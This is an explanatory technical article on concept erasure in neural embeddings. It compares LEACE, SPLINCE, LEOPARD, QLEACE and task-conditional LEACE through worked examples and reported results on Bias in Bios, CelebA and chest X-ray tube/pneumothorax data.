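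Two groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose a linear score takes the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 in four photographs with rulers and 0 in all photographs without one. Both groups average zero, yet a photograph with a ruler scores higher than one without in three of four comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Linear guardedness limits what a probe can gain by minimizing a convex loss, but some linear scores can still help tell the groups apart.

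### Iterative nullspace projection and RLACE

Before this result, researchers looked for the directions by training classifiers. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear classifier for the attribute and uses orthogonal projection to remove the direction of the classifier's weight vector from the embeddings. It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats until the classifiers can no longer predict the attribute.

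The weight vector of a good classifier usually points in a different direction from $c$. Take embeddings of two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero and variances 4 and 1, so $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, and let their covariances with the attribute be $c = (0.2, 0.2)$. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c = (0.05, 0.2)$. The second weight is larger because the second number has the same covariance with the attribute but a smaller variance. Deleting the direction (0.05, 0.2) turns $c$ into about (0.14, −0.04), which is still about half its original length, so a new classifier can still detect the attribute. A second round would delete the only remaining direction and, with it, the rest of the embedding's content.

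Real embeddings have more directions to spare, but INLP can still delete far more than necessary. Belrose and colleagues applied 20 rounds of INLP to BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, to remove a word's part of speech (noun, verb and 16 other categories). INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while their own method deleted 17. After INLP, a linear classifier still predicted part of speech better than always guessing the most common category.

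Ravfogel and colleagues followed INLP with RLACE in 2022. RLACE uses gradient descent to train an orthogonal projection to hide the attribute from a linear classifier, while training the classifier to predict it. It came close to erasing gender perfectly from BERT embeddings, which INLP did not. But the user has to choose how many dimensions to delete, and training is slow. Belrose and colleagues' formula was about 100 times faster and brought accuracy down to chance by deleting one direction.

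### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks, from all the maps that send $c$ to zero, the one that changes the embeddings least. If $x$ has mean zero, it minimizes the expected squared change

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Px - x\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Pc = 0.$$

The solution has three steps.

1. Whiten the embeddings by multiplying them by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$. The whitened embedding $y = Wx$ has variance one in every direction and no correlations between its coordinates. Its covariance with the attribute is $u = Wc$.
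2. Delete the component along $u$ by orthogonal projection.
3. Multiply by $W^{-1}$ to undo the whitening.

This is the smallest possible change. If we rotate the whitened axes so that the first lies along $u$, only $y_1$ covaries with the attribute. Each coordinate of the original embedding is a weighted sum $x_i = \sum_j v_{ij}y_j$, and the edited coordinate is another weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}y_j$, which has zero covariance with the attribute only if $a_{i1} = 0$. The $y_j$ are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the expected squared change in this coordinate is $\sum_j (a_{ij} - v_{ij})^2$. Under the constraint $a_{i1} = 0$, this is smallest when every other weight is unchanged.

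For an attribute with two values, the three steps reduce to one formula, with $\mu$ the mean embedding:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^T\Sigma^{-1}c}\;c.$$

The fraction is proportional to the score of the least-squares classifier for the attribute. LEACE moves each embedding parallel to the line between the two group means, by an amount that depends on this score. An attribute with $k$ values has up to $k-1$ such directions, which is why erasing 18 parts of speech removes 17 dimensions.

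In the two-number example, $c^T\Sigma^{-1}c = 0.05$, and LEACE subtracts $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$ from both coordinates. The variance of that sum is $0.04\times 4 + 0.64\times 1 = 0.8$, so the expected squared change over the two coordinates is 1.6. Orthogonal projection off $c$ subtracts $(x_1+x_2)/2$ from both coordinates, which has variance 1.25 and gives an expected squared change of 2.5. Both maps send $c = (0.2, 0.2)$ to zero, but LEACE changes the embedding less because the amount it subtracts depends mostly on the second number, which varies less.

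LEACE moves embeddings less than orthogonal projection does on average over the data, but it can move an individual embedding more. It shifts each coordinate of (2, 0) by 0.4, giving (1.6, −0.4), while orthogonal projection shifts each by 1, giving (1, −1). For (0, 1), however, the shift in each coordinate is 0.8 under LEACE and 0.5 under orthogonal projection.

#### What the smaller change bought

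Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset with labels for gender and profession. A profession classifier reached 77.3% accuracy on the edited BERT embeddings, against 79.3% on the originals. The classifier recognized the true profession at different rates for women and men, and the root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

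Refitting the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This is worrying for shared encoders, because teams that receive edited embeddings will normally fit their own probes. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores for women and men over all biographies, but not among nurses or surgeons separately.

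A second experiment compared LEACE with SAL, an eraser that removes the same covariance by orthogonal projection. Belrose and colleagues deleted part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, fitting the erasers from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their overall frequency alone. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Some loss would be expected if the models rely on grammar, but both erasers removed the same linear information about it, so most of the difference between them is probably due to SAL doing more damage to other information. SAL also doesn't adjust for the mean of the embeddings, which may explain part of the difference.

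LEACE can lengthen vectors because it is an oblique projection, which moves them at a slant to the surface they land on. In the example, (1, −1) becomes (1.6, −0.4), and its length grows from 1.41 to 1.65. At some layers of some models, vectors grew so much that the models' outputs broke down. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection until the total variance no longer grew. Any such mixture still sends $c$ to zero.

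Many CLIP pipelines rescale embeddings to length one before fitting a probe. Rescaling is nonlinear, so groups with equal means can have different means afterward. For example, a group containing (3, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same mean as a group in which every vector is (1, 0), but after rescaling the means are (0, 0) and (1, 0). An eraser for such a pipeline has to be fitted and applied after the rescaling to keep its guarantee.

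### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE uses no information about the task that the embeddings are for. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) added the constraint that the eraser must leave the embedding's covariance with the task label unchanged while still sending $c$ to zero. Like LEACE, their eraser is the map with the smallest expected change among those that satisfy its constraints. They introduced it as SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE.

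Suppose the covariance with the task label in the two-number example is (0.4, 0), so only the first number covaries with the task. LEACE changes this covariance to (0.32, −0.08), and SPLINCE leaves it unchanged. The table compares SPLINCE with the other two erasers.

| Eraser | Edited embedding | Expected squared change | Length of the weights a probe needs to output $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
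| LEACE | $(x_1-x_2)\cdot(0.8, -0.2)$ | 1.6 | 1.21 |
| SPLINCE | $(x_1-x_2)\cdot(1, 0)$ | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal projection | $(x_1-x_2)\cdot(0.5, -0.5)$ | 2.5 | 1.41 |

All three erasers keep only the number $x_1 - x_2$ but place it along different lines, so a probe fitted afterwards can read the same number from any of them. Holstege and colleagues proved that whenever two projections have the same kernel (the set of vectors they map to zero), an invertible linear map takes one set of edited embeddings to the other. A linear model fitted to either set, without regularization and with a loss that has a unique minimum, therefore makes the same predictions. The choice between LEACE, SPLINCE and SAL does not affect such a probe. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on chest X-ray embeddings, where the results of refitted linear models differed by at most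 0.009 between LEACE and SPLINCE.

The choice does matter in two common situations. One is a probe with regularization, a penalty on large weights. The same output needs weights of different lengths (last column of the table), so the penalty favors the task signal most under SPLINCE and least under orthogonal projection. The other is a classifier that is not refitted, such as CLIP's zero-shot classifier. With fixed weights of (1, 0.5), the score is $0.7(x_1-x_2)$ under LEACE, $0.25(x_1-x_2)$ under orthogonal projection and $1.0(x_1-x_2)$ under SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE in both situations and report fairer classification on heavily imbalanced data, as well as language models that lost stereotypes but kept related facts.

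SPLINCE fails if the covariances with the attribute and the task are parallel, because no map can both delete and keep the same vector. If they are nearly parallel, the map can distort the embeddings severely. Suppose the task covariance in the example points along (1, 0.9), close to the attribute's (1, 1). Keeping it requires the map $(10(x_1-x_2),\; 9(x_1-x_2))$, whose expected squared change is 848. This map preserves the covariance with the task but also greatly amplifies noise. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) separates the attribute from the task before running an eraser, and reports an average gain of 21.89 points in worst-group accuracy at comparable leakage.

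### Why a probe at chance can prove nothing

A linear probe for the attribute, trained on the same embeddings used to fit LEACE, will always be at chance after the edit, so it can't show whether the erasure works on other images. LEACE makes the sample means of the classes equal, so a probe fitted with the logistic loss gives every image the same score. This is true whether the eraser was fitted on 50 photographs or 50,000.

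He and colleagues measured how well an erased attribute can be recovered on new data. They used 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). They fitted LEACE on one set of celebrities, trained models to recover the erased attribute on a second set, and tested those models on a third. The ranges are across the four encoders.

| Model that predicts the erased attribute | AUROC after LEACE |
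|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained and tested on the eraser's fitting data | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear probe, new celebrities | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new celebrities | 0.863–0.903 |

The small excess of the linear probe over chance is about what one would expect from estimation error. In whitened coordinates, the mean of $n$ embeddings with $d$ coordinates misses the true mean by a squared distance of about $d/n$, because each coordinate contributes a variance of $1/n$. For the difference between two group means, with a share $p$ of the images in one group, the squared error is about

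$$\frac{d}{np} + \frac{d}{n(1-p)} = \frac{d}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

LEACE deletes the estimated difference, so an error of roughly this size stays in the embeddings, provided the original difference was much larger than the error. He and colleagues' embeddings have 768 dimensions, and each eraser was fitted on roughly 90,000 images. For an attribute that half the images have, the formula gives 0.034, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 if the scores are normally distributed.

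With 2,000 labeled skin photographs instead, the formula gives 1.5, which is 45 times as much. An eraser fitted on a set this small could look perfect on the photographs used to fit it but leave a lot of linear signal in new ones. Reducing the number of dimensions before fitting would lower the error but also discard information.

### Nonlinear models that recover the attribute

The neural network's scores of 0.863 to 0.903 have a different cause, which more fitting data wouldn't remove. Suppose that along some axis, photographs with rulers lie at +1 or −1 in equal numbers and photographs without rulers lie at 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE has nothing to delete there, but a model that squares the coordinate separates them perfectly. Gonen and Goldberg's nonlinear classifier recovered gender from edited word vectors in much the same way.

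How much this matters depends on who uses the embeddings. He and colleagues were concerned with privacy, where someone deliberately tries to recover a hidden attribute, so for them a figure of 0.9 means erasure has failed. A spurious attribute does harm only if a classifier trained for another purpose uses it, and a linear probe can't easily use information that takes a neural network to extract. If the downstream team trains a neural network on the embeddings, however, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and LEACE does nothing to discourage the network from learning the shortcut.

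#### Matching whole distributions

To stop nonlinear models from recovering a concept, an eraser has to match more than the groups' means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which looks for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' whole distributions coincide. It measures the difference between two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(x, x')$ be a similarity that falls from 1 toward 0 as two embeddings move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between groups. LEOPARD uses a Gaussian function of the distance for $k$, which makes the MMD zero only if the distributions are identical.

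In the ruler example, with $k = \exp(-t^2/2)$ at distance $t$, two random photographs with rulers have an average similarity of 0.57, two without rulers have 1, and a mixed pair has 0.61. The squared MMD is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so LEOPARD would delete this axis. LEACE leaves it in place because the difference between the means is zero.

LEOPARD uses the projection $P = UU^T$, where $U$ has $r$ columns, and trains $U$ to minimize the MMD plus a penalty that pushes the columns toward being orthonormal. A final step replaces the result with the nearest exact projection, which keeps $r$ dimensions. A smaller $r$ removes more of the attribute but also more of everything else, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single value is best. They also recommend running a version of LEACE first, because minimizing the MMD doesn't guarantee equal means.

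In reported tests on text embeddings, LEOPARD achieved better nonlinear erasure than earlier methods. It assumes that all information about the attribute lies in a deletable subspace. If the attribute is spread over many directions, the projection's rank $r$ has to be small.

Other nonlinear erasers change the embeddings with trained networks. *MANCE* (2026) describes one of them, Obliviator, as the state of the art. Obliviator repeatedly trains an encoder to lower the statistical dependence between embedding and attribute while preserving information about a task, and refines the result after each round. Like FairerCLIP, an eraser built around one task in this way loses the advantage of a shared encoder.

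An eraser's success against one nonlinear model is also weak evidence that it will work against other kinds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes an eraser and tests whether a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbor classifier can recover the concept from its output. On Bias in Bios, all three predicted gender with accuracy within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the 53.7% majority-guess baseline, while accuracy on professions stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%. On a set of tweets with a 50.1% baseline, the neural network reached only 52.9%, but the much simpler nearest-neighbor classifier reached 57.3%, so testing with the neural network alone would have underestimated the leak.

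### What a perfect eraser could keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much information can survive if no model of any kind can recover the attribute. Let $X$ be the embedding, $A$ the attribute and $Z$ the edited embedding, and measure information in bits. Perfect erasure means that $Z$ carries no information about $A$, or $I(Z;A) = 0$. The eraser sees only $X$, so $Z$ depends on $A$ only through $X$, and

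$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X\mid A) = I(Z;X\mid A) \le H(X\mid A).$$

The edited embedding can keep at most $H(X\mid A)$, the uncertainty about the embedding that remains for someone who already knows the attribute.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely embeddings, 500 of photographs with rulers and 500 without. An embedding then holds $\log_2 1000 = 9.97$ bits, and the bound is $\log_2 500 = 8.97$ bits, so perfect erasure needs to remove only one bit. One way to reach the bound is to pair each photograph that has a ruler with one that doesn't and give both the same new embedding. The 500 new embeddings contain no information about rulers, because each comes from one photograph with a ruler and one without.

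Reaching the bound does not guarantee that useful information survives, because the bound counts bits regardless of their usefulness. For example, an eraser can reach the bound and still lose the diagnosis if it pairs a melanoma photographed with a ruler with a harmless mole photographed without one. The proof also assumes that the list of possible embeddings is finite and that no embedding occurs in both groups. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defends the first assumption with the example of word vectors, since a vocabulary is finite, but new photographs have embeddings that were never on any list. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound may be unreachable for particular data.

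The same theory implies that if an imperfect eraser keeps $u$ bits in the edited embedding, the embedding must reveal at least $u - H(X\mid A)$ bits about the attribute. In the example, an embedding that keeps 9.5 bits reveals at least 0.53 bits.

Belrose and colleagues doubt that such limits can be reached in practice. They conjecture that no efficient method can prevent every nonlinear model from recovering an attribute without destroying the embeddings, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

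### When quadratic erasure backfires

Giving the groups equal means and equal covariance matrices is stricter than equalizing only their means, but less strict than making their distributions identical. A quadratic classifier, which can use products of coordinates, then does no better than a constant guess. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives the smallest edit that achieves this and calls it QLEACE. LEACE applies one map to all embeddings, while QLEACE uses a separate map for each group and so requires every example's group label.

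Researchers tested LEACE and QLEACE on images rather than embeddings. They tried to erase class information from three datasets of small images, then trained new networks to predict the class from the edited images. If erasure works, learning should become harder. LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss for every architecture and dataset. QLEACE slowed simple feedforward networks even more. But when two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, were trained on CIFAR-10 images edited with QLEACE, their loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then dropped sharply and ended below the loss of the same networks trained on unedited images.

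Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and attribute it to the separate maps, which can add information about the class. For example, a pixel might have values from 0 to 255 and a mean of 127.5 in both groups, but a standard deviation of 25 in group A and 75 in group B. Equalizing the standard deviations at 50 stretches group A's values around the mean by a factor of 2 and shrinks group B's by a third. Group B's values can now only lie between 42.5 and 212.5, so a value of 230 must come from group A, even though the groups have the same mean and variance. A quadratic classifier can't use this difference in range, but a flexible network can learn to use such differences across many pixels.

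Quirke and Belrose also tried a version that applies the same map to every picture. It can't add information about the class, but it leaves some quadratic information in place. On some datasets, convolutional networks trained on these pictures learned faster than networks trained on the LEACE pictures, as if the edit had served as data augmentation (altering training images to help a network generalize). They conclude that known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

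Embedding values aren't bounded the way pixel values are, so backfiring may be weaker in embeddings. Any eraser whose map depends on an example's label can still backfire, though, and linear or quadratic probes would not detect it. LEACE and SPLINCE avoid this risk because they apply the same map to every embedding.

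## The cost when the spurious attribute is correlated with the task

An attribute works as a shortcut only because it is correlated with the label, so the data used to erase it nearly always contain that correlation. LEACE does not account for this. It deletes the direction in which the attribute groups differ on average, and if the label groups also differ partly along that direction, some evidence for the label is lost too. The size of the loss depends mostly on the angle between the deleted direction and the direction that is useful for predicting the label.

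### What removal does to an overlapping direction

Let $u$ be a useful direction and $v$ the spurious one, both unit vectors with cosine $r$ between them. Orthogonal projection turns $u$ into $u - rv$, which has length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

An oblique projection can delete $v$ and leave $u$ exactly as it was, but it stretches other vectors. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that every linear map with both properties must stretch some vector by at least $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and that

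$$P = \frac{u\,(u - rv)^T}{1-r^2}$$

stretches none by more than that. At $r = 1$ no such map exists, since it would have to keep and delete the same vector.

| Cosine $r$ | Length of $u$ after orthogonal removal | Largest stretch if an oblique map keeps $u$ whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |

The oblique map preserves more of the task signal than orthogonal removal, but a refitted linear probe performs the same after either. For example, suppose the spurious direction is $v = (1, 0)$, the task direction is $u = (0.9, 0.44)$, and there is noise of size 0.1 in the second coordinate. Orthogonal removal leaves a signal of length 0.44 and noise of 0.1. The oblique map leaves a signal of length 1 but increases the noise to 0.23. The signal-to-noise ratio is 4.4 in both cases, as expected from the theorem of Holstege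 and colleagues that projections with the same kernel give refitted probes the same predictions.

A linear probe on the unedited embedding has the same loss if its output must not depend on $v$, because its weights must then be perpendicular to $v$ and can pick up only 0.44 of $u$. So if the encoder stores $u$ and $v$ at $r = 0.9$, any linear probe that is free of the attribute loses most of that signal, with or without erasure. The embedding may hold other evidence for the label that lies further from $v$.

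The overlap often comes from the fitting data rather than the encoder. Suppose an encoder stores a diagnosis and a chest tube on perpendicular axes. The diagnosis moves an embedding by 1 along its axis, and a tube moves it by 0.5 along the other. In the fitting data, 88% of patients with a tube have the disease, against 11% of those without. The difference between the average embeddings of the two groups is then (0.88 − 0.11, 0.5) = (0.77, 0.5). This vector has a cosine of 0.84 with the diagnosis axis, and removing it orthogonally shrinks the diagnosis signal to 54% of its length. If both groups had the same disease rate, the difference would be (0, 0.5), and removing it would leave the diagnosis signal intact.

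### A small network with two features on one axis

To test the worst case, Samanta and colleagues built a network that compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs all 16. Each input number is a feature that is present 10% of the time and, when present, has a size between 0.2 and 1. They fixed the encoder so that two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions, and then tried to remove B in 30 such networks. The AUROC in the table measures how well B's output detects B.

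| Edit | AUROC for B | Mean squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE fitted on B | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output to stay small | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both deletions more than doubled the error for A. After either one, the error was slightly higher than if the network had always answered zero for A, which would give an error of about 0.041.

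Training only the output layer did not affect A, since each output has its own weights. But it left the four-number representation unchanged, so the representation still contained B. When Samanta and colleagues restored just the bias of B's output to its value before the suppression, the AUROC for B rose to 0.820. Choosing between changing the representation and training only the output layer resembles choosing between editing an embedding and repairing the classifier on top.

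Training can give two features nearly opposite directions without anyone arranging it. In 1,200 networks that learned their own encoder, the cosine between A and B was below −0.9 in 5% of runs when the features occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together. The second condition also made both features rarer, so the increase may not be due to the correlation alone.

Further training largely removed the unwanted feature B in these networks. When the encoder was trained on the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's own output, B's contribution to the representation shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. A linear probe for B fell to about chance, though boosted decision trees still detected it with an AUROC of 0.718. Samanta and colleagues explain that B was independent of the other features, so it only interfered with the other outputs. If B is correlated with what the network still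 has to predict, keeping part of it can lower the error. A spurious attribute is correlated in this way, so I wouldn't count on the same shrinkage there. These results also come from a tiny synthetic network, and an encoder with 768 dimensions has much more room to keep features apart.

### Why equal group means distort the task score

He and colleagues showed that correlated labels cause trouble for linear erasers no matter how the encoder arranges its directions. They studied a privacy problem in which a hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse), but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. The tube drains that air, so its presence reveals past treatment. In their data, 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, against 11% of images without one. The difference, 0.77, is their measure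 of association, $\beta$.

The argument takes a few lines.

1. Suppose a linear probe on the erased embeddings gives an average score of 1 to images with a pneumothorax and 0 to the rest, whether or not there is a tube.
2. The average score is then 0.88 over all images with a tube and 0.11 over all images without one.
3. Erasure makes the average embeddings of the two groups equal, so every linear score must have the same average in both.
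4. These can't both be true, so a linear score that still separates sick from healthy on average must treat images with and without a tube differently within a diagnosis.

The simplest way to satisfy the constraint is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77.

| Image | Share of its tube group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tube, no pneumothorax | 89% | 0 |
| No tube, pneumothorax | 11% | 1 |
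| Tube, no pneumothorax | 12% | −0.77 |
| Tube, pneumothorax | 88% | 0.23 |

Both groups now average 0.11. The probe can still find untreated pneumothoraces, which score 1 against 0 for healthy lungs. Treated ones score only 0.23, so the probe will often confuse them with healthy lungs. The large gap between treated and untreated cases also makes the score a good indicator of which pneumothorax patients have a tube. A score could also meet the constraint by separating sick from healthy about eight times more widely in images without tubes than in images with them, but sick patients' scores would again depend on whether they had a tube.

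When task and attribute are correlated, global erasure therefore either removes the embedding's linear signal for the task or leaves the attribute linearly readable within at least one class. He and colleagues prove a version of this for models of any kind. If the edited embedding is completely independent of the tube, any score computed from it that is informative about the diagnosis must still depend on the tube within a diagnosis. Stronger nonlinear erasers have the same problem. So does SPLINCE, which preserves the linear task signal by design and must therefore keep some within-class signal of the attribute.

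Within-class leakage can remain even when the spurious attribute and the task are uncorrelated. Suppose the diagnosis and the presence of a tube are independent fair coin flips, and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone then gives no information about the tube, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can tell whether a tube is present.

### Erasing within each class

The remedy that He and colleagues propose starts from an identity. Let $x$ be the embedding, $z$ the tube and $q$ the share of images with a pneumothorax. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the covariance of $x$ with $z$ among images with and without a pneumothorax, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average embeddings of those two classes, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares of images with a tube in them. Then

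$$\text{Cov}(x,z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The part containing $\mu_1-\mu_0$ points along the diagnosis. It appears only because tubes are more common among the sick, and it tilted the deleted direction toward the diagnosis axis in the two-axis example. LEACE sets the whole sum to zero.

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) instead removes $c_0$ and $c_1$ and leaves the diagnosis part alone. It follows the same procedure as LEACE but deletes up to two directions rather than one. Fitting it requires images labeled for both the diagnosis and the tube. The hospital then applies one fixed matrix to every image, including unlabeled ones.

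After TC-LEACE edits the embeddings, a linear score on the fitting data has the same average, within each diagnosis, for cases with a tube as for cases without one. In the two-axis example, TC-LEACE deletes the tube axis and leaves the diagnosis axis unchanged.

### Chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested both erasers on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts marked every pneumothorax and chest tube. Of these images, 3,196 had a pneumothorax, 1,423 had a tube, and 1,253 had both. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays from other sources. For each test, they fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained models to detect the tube from the embeddings on a second group, and took all measurements on a third.

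All figures in the table are AUROCs. "Clear" images show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

| What the model has to tell apart | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax or not, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax or not, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Untreated pneumothorax from clear, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated pneumothorax from clear, linear probe | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
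| Tube or not, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube or not within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube or not within a diagnosis, stronger of two models | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's overall AUROC by 0.176. As expected, most of the drop came from pairs of a treated pneumothorax and a clear image, which make up about 39% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC. Treated pneumothoraces were easier to detect than untreated ones before the edit and much harder afterward. TC-LEACE reduced the drop to 0.042.

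The neural network lost only 0.021 with LEACE, so the diagnosis was still in the embeddings, in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. The protection is also mostly limited to linear probes. After either edit, logistic regression had trouble detecting the tube within a diagnosis, but a small neural network did much better, and TC-LEACE hindered it no more than LEACE did.

The leak is also easy to miss. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, because most tubes are in patients with a pneumothorax. After LEACE, models given only the embeddings reached 0.804. An auditor who compared these two numbers would conclude that the embeddings contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, although the tube can still be predicted within each diagnosis at 0.771. The same audit would rate TC-LEACE, at 0.857, as leaking more than LEACE, when the two leak about equally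 within a diagnosis.

The results were similar for two other encoders, DINOv2 and the biomedical model BiomedCLIP. LEACE lowered their linear probe scores by 0.169 and 0.170, and TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of that loss. TC-LEACE's within-class leakage was about 0.02 higher than LEACE's on both encoders, a small difference but outside the error bars.

The weak point of TC-LEACE is the rarity of images that show a tube without a pneumothorax. The whole collection has only 170 of them, and each eraser had about 100 from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. By the formula for estimation error used earlier for LEACE, the squared error of that direction is about 8, against 0.034 for an eraser fitted on CelebA. Among patients without a pneumothorax, logistic regression detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 against 0.608). When He and colleagues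 fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they released, the figure was 0.502 for TC-LEACE and 0.564 for LEACE. So LEACE leaves a within-class trace of the tube even without estimation error on the released images, and the extra trace after TC-LEACE comes largely from having too few examples.

### Predicting the cost from the unedited embeddings

A team can estimate the damage before it erases anything. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and the probe separates sick from healthy equally well with and without a tube, erasure lowers the AUROC for treated pneumothoraces against clear images from $a$ to

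$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $a$ is the AUROC among images without tubes. With $a = 0.886$ and $\beta = 0.77$ this gives 0.61, and the measured value was 0.614. The match is closer than the method deserves. The full version, which allows the groups to differ, predicted that these mixed pairs would cost 0.146 of overall AUROC, and they cost 0.128. He and colleagues put the overestimate down to the guarantee holding only partly on new patients.

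They then tested the prediction on CelebA, using the 85 attribute pairs and four encoders from their experiment on recovery after LEACE. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the attribute to erase. The most strongly associated pair was smiling and high cheekbones, at 0.684. Most pairs were only weakly associated, and the top third averaged 0.226.

The prediction from unedited embeddings missed the measured loss on mixed pairs by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of its variation. A regression on the strength of association alone missed by 0.014 and explained about half. The loss therefore depends on how well the probe separates the classes before editing, as well as on how correlated the two attributes are.

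The advantage of TC-LEACE was less clear. Before the main experiment, He and colleagues had fixed the hypothesis that it would lower the linear probe's loss on mixed pairs relative to LEACE, averaged over all 85. The loss was lower on every encoder, by 0.0065 to 0.0071, but the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109 after correction for twelve tests, so the hypothesis failed. In the third of the pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it did very slightly worse, probably because it deletes up to two directions where LEACE deletes one. If the attribute and the task are nearly independent, plain LEACE is the better choice, and it needs fewer labels.

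### Subtracting the group difference made the leak worse

An older defense for chest X-ray embeddings uses regression to estimate how the average embedding changes with the protected attribute, then subtracts that change from each image's embedding according to the image's label. In He and colleagues' test, a neural network could detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis more easily after this edit than before. The AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 on DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 on BiomedCLIP.

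The two-axis example shows how this can happen. Within a diagnosis, a tube originally shifts an embedding by (0, 0.5). The method subtracts the group difference, (0.77, 0.5), from the embedding of every image with a tube. Within a diagnosis, images with and without a tube then differ by (−0.77, 0). The edit has removed the tube's original effect but added a larger one along the diagnosis axis. QLEACE carries the same risk because its edit also depends on each example's own label.

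### How many attributes fit within a damage budget

The experiments so far measure damage to one task. *MANCE* (2026) measures damage to several other attributes at once, using CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces. Its erasure method trains a neural network to predict the unwanted attribute, then moves each embedding a small step in the direction that removes the attribute's signal. The step is restricted to directions in which the embedding's nearest neighbors vary, so that the result still resembles the embedding of a real photograph. The method then repeats the process with new networks.

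The experiment erased each of the 40 CelebA attributes in turn. It measured the damage as the average loss of accuracy on five control attributes, either the five most correlated with the erased attribute (the target) or the five least correlated. For the target "male", the most correlated controls include wearing lipstick (correlation 0.80) and heavy makeup. The table gives the number of targets, out of 40, for which an eraser stayed within the allowed loss. It compares Obliviator with MANCE++, the strongest version of the method, which first runs LEACE and a correction of the covariances.

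| Allowed loss on controls | Least correlated, MANCE++ | Least correlated, Obliviator | Most correlated, MANCE++ | Most correlated, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39 | 15 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 points | 40 | 29 | 34 | 15 |

With a one-point budget, MANCE++ could erase only half as many attributes when the controls were correlated with the target. The test sets had only 300 images each, so a one-point difference is hard to measure reliably. For the most strongly correlated pairs, no eraser could remove the target completely and stay within budget because, for example, a classifier that still detects lipstick also predicts gender fairly well.

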